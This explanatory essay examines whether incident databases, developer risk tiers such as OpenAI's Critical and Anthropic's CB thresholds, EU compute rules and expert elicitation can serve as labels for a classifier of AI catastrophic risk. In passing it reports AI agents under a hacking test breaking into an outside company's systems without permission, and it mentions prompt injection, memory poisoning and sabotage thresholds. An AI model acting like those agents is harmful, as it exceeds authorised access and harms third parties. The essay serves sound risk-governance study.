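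Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score. If six sets of instructions each lead to the right answer half the time, with independent errors, the best of them will get about seven out of ten incidents right on average, although none is better than a coin toss. The MIT team acknowledges the problem and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

### Easier questions and shared mistakes

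Raters agree better when the question is narrower. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide whether incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving an automated vehicle. They compared its answers with those of three people for vehicle incidents and four people for harm from chatbots. On the overall yes-or-no decision, the average kappa between humans was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Between the model and the humans, it was 0.69 and 0.81. These kappas count every disagreement equally, so they are not directly comparable with the MIT figures.

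The overall result for vehicles was good, but on whether the right kind of harm had occurred, the model agreed with the humans less than they agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.51 versus 0.80). Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. They plot one perfect match between the model and a human but don't rely on it, because they suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to that rater.

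Raters can agree perfectly on the type of failure. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into the same classes, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a chatbot had made up. Both raters classified these by their consequence, legal liability, rather than their cause, an error in the model. Another pair could have classified them by cause and agreed just as perfectly. The agreement shows that the categories are usable, but it is not evidence about whether people can agree on severity.

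A much larger project had worse results. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk by a vote of three models. A human reviewer then labeled 1,200 incidents without seeing the votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overrode the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 (46%), so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the models' votes corrected the reviewer's mistakes or the reviewer deferred to a confident majority.

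Of the incidents assigned to each category, the share that belonged there ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for attacks on the databases that models search by similarity of meaning. Lambros and Wilson blame ambiguous categories more than the models. For example, a deepfake video of a politician could count as misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI or a way past a safety filter. Their account is inconsistent about incidents that fit no category. They report that the models' consensus labeled 2,394 incidents this way, but later say that the classifier never used that label, although about 38% of the human-labeled set fit no category.

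Adding models to a vote helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.8% of the questions. If their errors all come from the same misleading headlines, all three will be wrong on 20%. The vote would then always be unanimous, and anyone who treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would trust these worse labels more. Language models learn from much of the same text, and here they also read the same incident reports, so their errors are probably closer to shared than independent.

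### What gets into the database

Even perfect ratings would only cover the incidents that reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to get there. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database.

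Some harms are more likely to pass the filters than others. A fatal crash of an automated car or a chatbot's shocking reply in English has a good chance of being included, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press has almost none. Most reports also come from a small group of people. At the time of the study, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods sent in stories they happened to read.

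This kind of selection can create false patterns. Suppose that famous companies as a group cause 100 minor harms and 10 deaths, and obscure companies cause the same. Newspapers report all the deaths and all the minor harms at famous companies, but only 10 of the minor harms at obscure ones. In a database built from these reports, 9% of the famous companies' incidents are fatal, compared with 50% of the obscure companies'. A classifier trained on it would rate incidents at famous companies as less likely to be fatal, even though the two groups are equally dangerous.

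The record also underrepresents new attacks and attacks that defences usually stop. Security practitioners surveyed for the OWASP project ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, as the greatest risk. It ranked twelfth in the incident data of Lambros and Wilson, who attribute the low ranking partly to companies defending against it. Poisoning an AI agent's long-term memory ranked fourth with the practitioners and sixteenth in the incident data.

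The cause of many incidents is uncertain too. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Counted as one incident, the scandal was severe enough to bring down a government. If editors had filed each family's case separately, the database would contain thousands of less severe incidents, and a classifier would learn something quite different from the same events.

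### Harms without a denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls finding this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested in covering harms.

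The incident databases don't show which of these explanations is right. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. But new entries don't all describe recent events, as Atherton notes of the earlier batch. The OECD's separate monitor of AI news shows incidents attracting more media attention but falling as a share of all AI news.

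Mengesha and colleagues show that raw incident numbers can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. Their tool estimated two instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the increase came from two entries that described broad patterns rather than single cases. They then made their own estimate from usage figures, assuming that OpenAI's data applied to other companies' chatbots. It suggested that such conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third.

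Many areas have no agreed denominator for calculating rates of harm. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient encounter in which AI is active. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms.

EPSS gets negative examples from its numbered list of vulnerabilities, which includes those that were never exploited. The AI Incident Database contains only incidents and near incidents, so it has no entries for systems that ran without trouble. A classifier trained on it could learn to rank incidents by severity after they happen, but not to predict which systems are likely to have one.

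### What automated driving can show

Santoro says automated driving is the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely disappears, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues use 537 such incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. So crashes nearly doubled while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

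Even here, the mileage used as the denominator was partly guesswork. The industry's mileage totals covered the wrong months and stopped in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues filled the gap using two milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and an estimate of Waymo's market share.

The crash count in the numerator is also imperfect. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that early crash reports may be incomplete or unverified and that several may describe the same crash. More important, companies drive in different cities, on different roads and in different weather. A company that moved half its fleet to wide suburban streets could lower its crash rate without improving its software.

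Most of the reported incidents involve property damage. Severe ones are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. A falling rate of minor collisions is even weaker evidence about the risk of a failure that would affect every car at once, such as a faulty update sent overnight to the whole fleet. Such a failure could kill more than 50 people, and its probability depends on how the company tests and releases updates rather than on the number of miles driven.

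### Near misses

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, such as an early entry about Uber's automated cars running red lights. The Tracker's scale, however, rates the harm an incident caused, and other systems put harmless events in a separate class. For example, when the OECD monitor's software finds a plausible danger but no actual harm, it labels the event a "hazard" instead of an incident.

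In one incident in 2026, AI agents undergoing a test of their hacking skills got into an outside company's computers without permission. Suppose the company finds the intrusion within days, nobody is hurt, and the only losses are some exposed internal data and the cost of the investigation. Suppose also that hospitals and power companies download software from the victim. A rater might score the incident as follows, first for realised severity and then for potential severity, the harm it could plausibly have caused if the intrusion had gone unnoticed for another month and the agents had altered that software:

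| Kind of harm | Realised severity | Potential severity |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 | 3 |
| Damage to infrastructure | 1 | 4 |
| Financial loss | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy infringement | 2 | 3 |
| **Highest rating** | **2** | **4** |

These ratings are illustrative, but the gap between the columns matters for training. Suppose the data contain 100 such break-ins, all stopped in time, and 100 investment scams. For realised severity, 80 of the break-ins are rated 1 and 20 are rated 2, while 70 of the scams are rated 2 and 30 are rated 3. A classifier that minimises its squared error will give each group its average label, 1.2 for break-ins and 2.3 for scams. It will score the next break-in among the least serious incidents in the database, which is correct by the standard of its labels.

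Near misses are some evidence of safety, which is an argument for using realised severity as the label. If 100 break-ins caused little harm, the defences may be good, and a large enough sample would include rare disasters in their proper proportion. But by the rule of three, 100 break-ins without a catastrophe are compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as 3%. A classifier trained on those 100 would learn that break-ins are minor, even though the low harm could be due to luck.

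Labels for potential severity would avoid this, but they would be less reliable. Raters would have to decide how much they may change the details of an incident. Adding another month without detection seems reasonable, but some raters might also move the attack to a nuclear power station, and with enough changes almost any incident becomes catastrophic. Reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 when rating actual harm, and they would probably agree less about potential harm. Safety engineers have formal methods for working out how close a near miss came to disaster, but these need far more detail than a news report provides.

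A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, does not rely on severity ratings for the most dangerous cases. It lists events that should trigger a response before anyone has confirmed harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's parameters and a developer's loss of control over its system. Two investigators don't need to agree on how bad an incident might have been before they check whether AI agents left their test environment.

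## Can risk levels set by developers and regulators serve as labels?

Severity ratings describe incidents, but a classifier that scores AI systems needs labels for the systems themselves. Developers and regulators already assign some. OpenAI rated one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, and European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used enough computation. Such levels are risk tiers, defined in *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) as categories based on expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards apply to a system. They look promising as labels because the people who assign them can test a model before its release instead of waiting years for the answer. However, *Risk Tiers* also notes that most tiers so far rest on tests of what a model can do, without an estimate of how likely or how severe the harm would be.

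### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. In biology and chemistry, for example, a High model can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold for deaths is between California's and the MIT scale's, and the financial threshold is above both.

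OpenAI starts with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can accept them or ask for deeper work such as a laboratory study. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and no formula turns the scores into a level. The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

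The level mostly describes what the model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, so a High model keeps its level whether its filters are strong or weak.

### Anthropic's thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise a new weapon would otherwise require. The third threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage from a position of trust, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

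Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, its staff present evidence and arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and Anthropic addresses California's definition in other documents. Anthropic's risk levels therefore don't answer the question about model M either.

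Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in use in 2025, a model could keep the standard ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A model could therefore move up a level because Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached a threshold.

### Uses and training compute in EU law

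One of the EU AI Act's two ways of classifying AI depends on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It treats systems as high-risk if they are safety components of certain regulated products or if they serve listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Chatbots and some other systems must meet disclosure requirements, and most of the rest, including spam filters, face few requirements or none. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants and a minimal-risk one when it suggests recipes. A provider may also conclude that its own system is not high-risk, despite serving a listed purpose, because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

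These categories are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool is high-risk because it could treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but hardly anyone thinks it could kill 50 people. A classifier trained on these levels would learn to detect discrimination and unsafe products, not catastrophic risk.

The Act's other classification applies to general-purpose models. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model should be exempt from the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

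A classifier given training compute as a feature could reproduce the presumption perfectly by learning the 10²⁵ cutoff, without learning anything about danger. Like the law, it would put models trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ and 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations in different classes. The cutoff also becomes less informative as training methods improve. Anthropic uses an illustrative threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency to explain its own threshold for AI research. If efficiency improved that much every year, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations with about 0.67 × 10²⁵ a year later, and the presumption would not cover the newer model.

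### Seven decisions and a rule

Developers have based their published decisions on quite different grounds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) published its decision on Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces what Anthropic wrote about CB-2 in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. The table adds two decisions from 2025 and the EU's compute rule.

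| Model | Level | Stated ground | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them | Failure to exclude a capability |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | Management decision |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the AI research threshold | Assessment that Anthropic called more subjective than it would like | Judgment that a capability is absent |
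| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | CB-1 safeguards apply, CB-2 not crossed | Arguments made for earlier models still hold | Judgment that a capability is absent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Evaluations of cyber capability | Measured capability |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary evaluations and expert assessments | Failure to exclude a capability |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | More evidence and further evaluations | Measured capability |
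| Any model above 10²⁵ operations | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | Training compute | Legal rule |

Anthropic had trouble ruling out a dangerous weapons capability in Claude Opus 4 and a dangerous research capability in Claude Opus 4.6. It gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards but recorded Opus 4.6 as below the threshold. Both decisions may be reasonable because the capabilities differ. But Anthropic also warned that the research threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had recorded the model as below the threshold. A data set that kept only the risk level would label Opus 4.6 as below the threshold and omit this uncertainty.

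Pooling risk labels from different developers can treat a 10% chance of a dangerous capability the same as a 90% chance. Suppose a cautious developer has ten models, each with a 10% chance of having the capability. It can't rule the capability out in any of them, so it labels all ten positive, though on average only one has it. Another developer labels a model positive only when it is 90% sure, so on average nine out of ten of its positives have the capability.

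Astra's label changed in 25 days. OpenAI sensibly paused some internal work on the model and monitored the rest more closely before the final decision. But anyone building a training set in the last week of August would still have had to label Astra Critical, label it not Critical, or leave it out.

### What a classifier would learn from them

Only one model in the table, Astra, is designated Critical. A classifier could fit that label with a rule about finding software flaws or equally well with the rule "made by OpenAI after July 2026", and the data give no reason to prefer the first. The classifier's designers also need Critical examples for both training and testing, and they can use Astra for only one of these.

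Adding the other levels produces more positives, but those positives don't all mean the same thing. "Critical" is OpenAI's term and "CB-2" is Anthropic's, so the developer's name alone predicts which labels a model can receive. A classifier trained on all of them as a single "dangerous" class would learn each company's policy and degree of caution. It would have little basis for scoring models from developers that publish no levels. If its designers coded those missing levels as "low", a company could lower its models' scores by not assessing them.

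Safeguards could also mislead the classifier. OpenAI requires strong protections against misuse before it releases a model it rates High, so models with strict biology filters will tend to be labeled High in the training data. A classifier that receives safeguards as features may learn to treat filters as a sign of danger. It would then give a lower score to an equally capable model that anyone can download without filters. The designers could remove safeguards from the features, but the classifier would then lack information it needs to estimate risk.

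### New definitions for the same model

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In April 2025 the company dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that these levels may have had no practical function but argues that they gave people a scale for comparing models. Their removal is a serious loss for a classifier, because a model far below High now has the same label as one just below it.

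In the same update, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's categories, to handle it through other policies. A model rated Medium for persuasion in March 2025 would have had no persuasion rating by May, although its ability to persuade people was the same.

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI research several times. From March 2025 it had two thresholds, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later, the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both thresholds with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A model that could do the work of every junior researcher but speed up progress only modestly would have changed from positive to negative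 on 24 February.

In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold was double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. This difference can change a model's label. In Anthropic's illustration, a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to multiplying the computation used in training by 9, so double the rate means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81. A model that doubled researchers' productivity and raised the yearly gain from 9 to 20 would meet the threshold on the productivity reading but fall far short on the other. By July, a model also met the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

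The changes to CB-2 move the line in both directions. In February a model crossed it by giving significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support, if the resulting weapon could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In July the model had to replace a scarce specialist, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough. Consider two hypothetical models:

- Model A speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs the specialist. It is positive under the February text and negative under the July text.
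- Model B replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as bad as COVID-19. It is negative under the February text and positive under the July text.

Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification and believes that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold also place them below the new one. It may well be right about those models, but ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgment alone and that outside reviewers might disagree. Anyone training a classifier on labels from before and after the change would need to record which wording applied to each label.

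A threshold can also shift when its baseline changes. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a model could still be rated High in 2027 even if it added nothing to what free models already offered. The draft rating scale published in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead uses a baseline that moves as models improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A fixed baseline keeps labels comparable over time, but it reflects the difference a new model makes less closely than a moving baseline does.

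### Developers grade their own models

A high risk level can delay a product and force its developer to spend money on security. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had good reason to revise a document whose main ideas dated from 2023, but it decides both whether a model is Critical and what that level requires.

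Companies also have reasons to give high ratings. Announcing a dangerous capability advertises a powerful model and may give the company a reputation for candor. Vague definitions allow the motives for both low and high ratings to influence the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online critique, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, because AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work.

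Outside checks on these decisions are limited. OpenAI commits to using independent evaluators if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and if they are available. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that one has not, no review is required unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

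Such an error can occur in good faith. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company acknowledged that it had not always recognised accelerations in model development immediately and might miss one in future. Anthropic also said in the filing that it had not found any current model to be over the self-improvement threshold but might soon reach it. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

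The consequences of admitting that a model has crossed a risk threshold also depend on the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises what Anthropic now commits to regardless of what its competitors do. For weapons, it will keep at least its ASL-3 protections. For sabotage, it will describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. For automated research, it will pursue goals from a published roadmap, though it does not treat those goals as hard commitments. Milder consequences could lead companies to label their models more honestly, because they would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, though critics might reasonably prefer stricter ones.

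If a regulator collected labels from companies' legal filings, the risk levels would still be set by the developers. In the document that explains its compliance with California law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI (2026) describes its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and applies relevant parts of it.

### Risk matrices, and what tiers are for

Even an independent and consistent assessor would lose information by sorting risks into tiers. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side, bands of severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Caputo and colleagues sketch one in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

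Suppose a matrix treats probabilities below 10% as low and those from 10% to 50% as medium, and treats 100 to 1,000 deaths as medium severity. It rates a medium-severity event Low if the probability is low and Medium if the probability is medium.

| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 11% | 110 | Medium | 12.1 |
| Risk B | 9% | 900 | Low | 81 |

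Risk B has the lower rating but nearly seven times the expected loss of Risk A. Narrower bands would help, but this kind of error can still occur near any boundary. Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe risks tend to be less probable, as with A and B. For pairs like this one, the matrix would always pick the smaller risk, while a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since most people expect small harms to be much more common than catastrophes.

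OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels by capability rather than with a matrix, but a model at a higher level can still have a lower expected loss. A High model with a million users might have a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people, or 50 expected deaths. A Critical model that only fifty vetted testers can use might have a 0.001% chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million, or 10 expected deaths. The Critical model is more capable, but its expected loss is lower because so few people can use it.

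Defenders of tiers can reply that a tier is meant to trigger safeguards early enough and doesn't have to estimate the damage a model could do. Anthropic built its original policy on "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. On this view, OpenAI was right to treat ChatGPT agent as High before it had proof.

The reply is a good defence of tiers, but it makes them harder to use as labels. Suppose that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss. On expected cost alone, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.2%. A model with a 0.3% chance of causing the loss and a model with a 60% chance should then get the same tier, so the tier shows only that the probability is above 0.2%. If engineers cut the cost of the safeguards to $2 million, the threshold falls to 0.02%,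 and a model with a 0.1% chance moves up a tier without having changed. To infer probabilities from tiers, a classifier's designers would need to know what each developer thought its safeguards would cost and prevent.

Caputo and colleagues would prefer to define each tier as a given probability of a given amount of harm, wherever risk modeling allows it. They consider cybersecurity a promising place to start, because attackers will probably exploit weak systems before hardened ones and companies already report many attacks. Pandemics and loss of control over an AI system have no frequent small cases to count, so their probabilities would have to come largely from expert judgment.

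## Can expert probability estimates serve as labels?

A risk tier doesn't show what probability, if any, the people who assigned it had in mind. In expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates, the experts give a probability directly. Engineers have long used it for events too rare to estimate from past frequency, such as serious reactor accidents. A panel could read the target for model M, with its thresholds and its deadline of 1 March 2032, and answer in the same unit as the classifier's score. The regulator would have a label, say 3%, within weeks, but nobody could check whether it was right.

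### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

The most common procedure is the Delphi method, which dates from the early Cold War. It has four steps:

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone, with a number and reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and send everyone a summary of the numbers and the reasons.
3. Each expert reads the summary and either revises the estimate or keeps it.
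4. After a few rounds, the organisers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the median or the mean.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without embarrassment, and the feedback clears up disagreements that come from misreading the question. However, if an expert moves from 30% to 10% after seeing that most of the others said 5%, the final numbers don't show whether the expert learned something from the others' reasons or just disliked being the outlier.

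A simple Delphi average counts every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the actual expert did.

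| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expert B** | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| **Expert C** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Only 8 of the 20 true values fell inside Expert C's ranges, so C is badly overconfident. Even if C's ranges were several times as informative as A's, C would have almost no influence on the result.

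Organisers can run the same kind of check within a Delphi study. In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a panel answered 11 calibration questions, so the organisers could score the individual experts and the combined estimate against the true answers.

Cooke's method weights experts by their skill on test questions, which is useful if that skill carries over to the question that matters. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but experts on AI catastrophe can be tested only on other things, such as next year's benchmark scores. Using the method for AI catastrophe therefore requires evidence that people who predict benchmarks well also predict catastrophes well.

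### The MIT panel's estimates

The MIT study that supplied the high threshold for "catastrophic" discussed earlier used the Delphi method. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. In the second and third rounds, experts saw histograms of the panel's earlier answers and the anonymous reasons given for them. The survey software filled in each person's previous answers to save time, so experts who left an estimate unchanged may have reconsidered it or just skipped the page.

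The experts estimated the severity of harm from 24 kinds of risk over five years. Under "business as usual", with no new AI-specific mitigations, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Even with "pragmatic" mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%. These four had the highest expected severity:

| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
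|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true risk could lie far outside them if the experts share a mistake.

The way Saeri and colleagues recruited experts may have biased their sample. They invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts, especially in their own specialties, the only areas where they rated severity. Suppose that 100 researchers put a risk at 30%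 and 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If half of the worried researchers take part but only 5% of the others do, the survey average will be nearly 17%, even though everyone answered honestly.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The 24 estimates therefore can't be combined into one probability of catastrophe. If the 18 higher risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were mostly different names for the same few disasters, that chance could be close to the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The team did not ask for this joint probability and warns that the outcomes are probably correlated.

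### How a slow loss becomes a catastrophe

The experts' written comments suggest that some of them were not imagining a disaster. One, writing about discrimination, thought it would be hard to keep the damage from biased decisions below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss. The expert was apparently adding up many small losses from unfair hiring, insurance and lending.

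The same expert was sure that the damage from unintentional bias would exceed $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years. That was the draft scale's threshold for catastrophe, so under that scale this expert should have put the chance of catastrophe near 100%. The team raised the threshold after a pilot with six experts. Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from biased AI decisions or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI, a choice that could change the estimate just as much.

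A label of 20% may combine one expert's fear of an engineered pandemic with another's forecast of gradual economic damage, and a classifier trained on that label could not distinguish the two. The percentage is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts gave to the top severity level, "Catastrophic". MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a web page that presents the results, incorrectly describes it as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

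The larger obstacle is that the study rates kinds of risk, not AI systems. Its 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities covers all AI worldwide over five years. A regulator scoring 100 models can't assign that number to each, because 100 models with a 21.5% chance each would be expected to cause more than 21 catastrophes. Dividing it equally gives each model about 0.2%. Either way, every model gets the same label, and a classifier can't learn from identical labels what makes one model more dangerous than another.

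A regulator could instead ask a panel about each model separately. Twenty experts and 100 models would require 2,000 estimates, which is a lot of work but possible. The value of the answers would depend on how well experts estimate such risks.

### Disagreement among experts

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely the most extreme outcome is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The question had no deadline, which may explain some of the spread, but hardly all of it.

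The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion would bring people's risk estimates closer together. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran for four months in 2022 with 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections. The organisers encouraged both groups to be accurate and to persuade each other, but the groups' final estimates of existential risk still differed roughly tenfold. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the median estimated probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

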